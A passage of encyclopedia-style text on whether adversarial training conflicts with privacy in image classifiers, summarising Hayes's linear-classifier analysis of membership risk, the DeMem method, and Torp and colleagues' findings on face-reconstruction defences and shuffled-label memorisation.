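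Hayes replied that the conflict isn't inevitable. He analysed a linear classifier for two classes with normally distributed features, and measured membership risk by the gap between training and test loss. Suppose each feature averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary can change each feature by up to 0.05. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training makes the gap 3% smaller with 50 training records, leaves it almost unchanged with 100, and makes it 21 times larger with 1,000, where the gap under ordinary training is very small.

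The published formula gives some features a negative weight when the best weight is zero, so these figures use a corrected version. The correction changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Much larger perturbations also nearly eliminate the gap, but only because training then sets almost every weight to zero. So in this model, adversarial training helps privacy when data are scarce or when the classifier learns almost nothing. Hayes reports that training-set size and perturbation size also affect the privacy risk on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

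*DeMem* (2024) reduces memorisation of individual records during adversarial training. It reports better membership privacy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while keeping the classifier robust.

More recent evidence of a conflict comes from a different attack, in which an adversary with full access to a face-recognition network tries to generate recognisable pictures of the people it was trained on. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reports that several defences against this attack also made the networks easier to fool with altered inputs, and that a straight line through the two measures explained 95% of the variation. Torp and colleagues then trained networks to rely on features that help classification but are invisible to people and can be destroyed by small changes. The share of reconstructions that a separate network matched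 to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the networks became easier to fool.

Membership inference can succeed on a network where reconstruction fails. Torp and colleagues also trained networks on faces with shuffled names, which forced the networks to memorise each image. The reconstruction attack failed on these networks. But a ResNet-152 trained this way returned the shuffled name for 99.6% of its training images, and it could match a shuffled name on a new image only by chance. An adversary who knew the shuffled names could therefore identify almost every training image.
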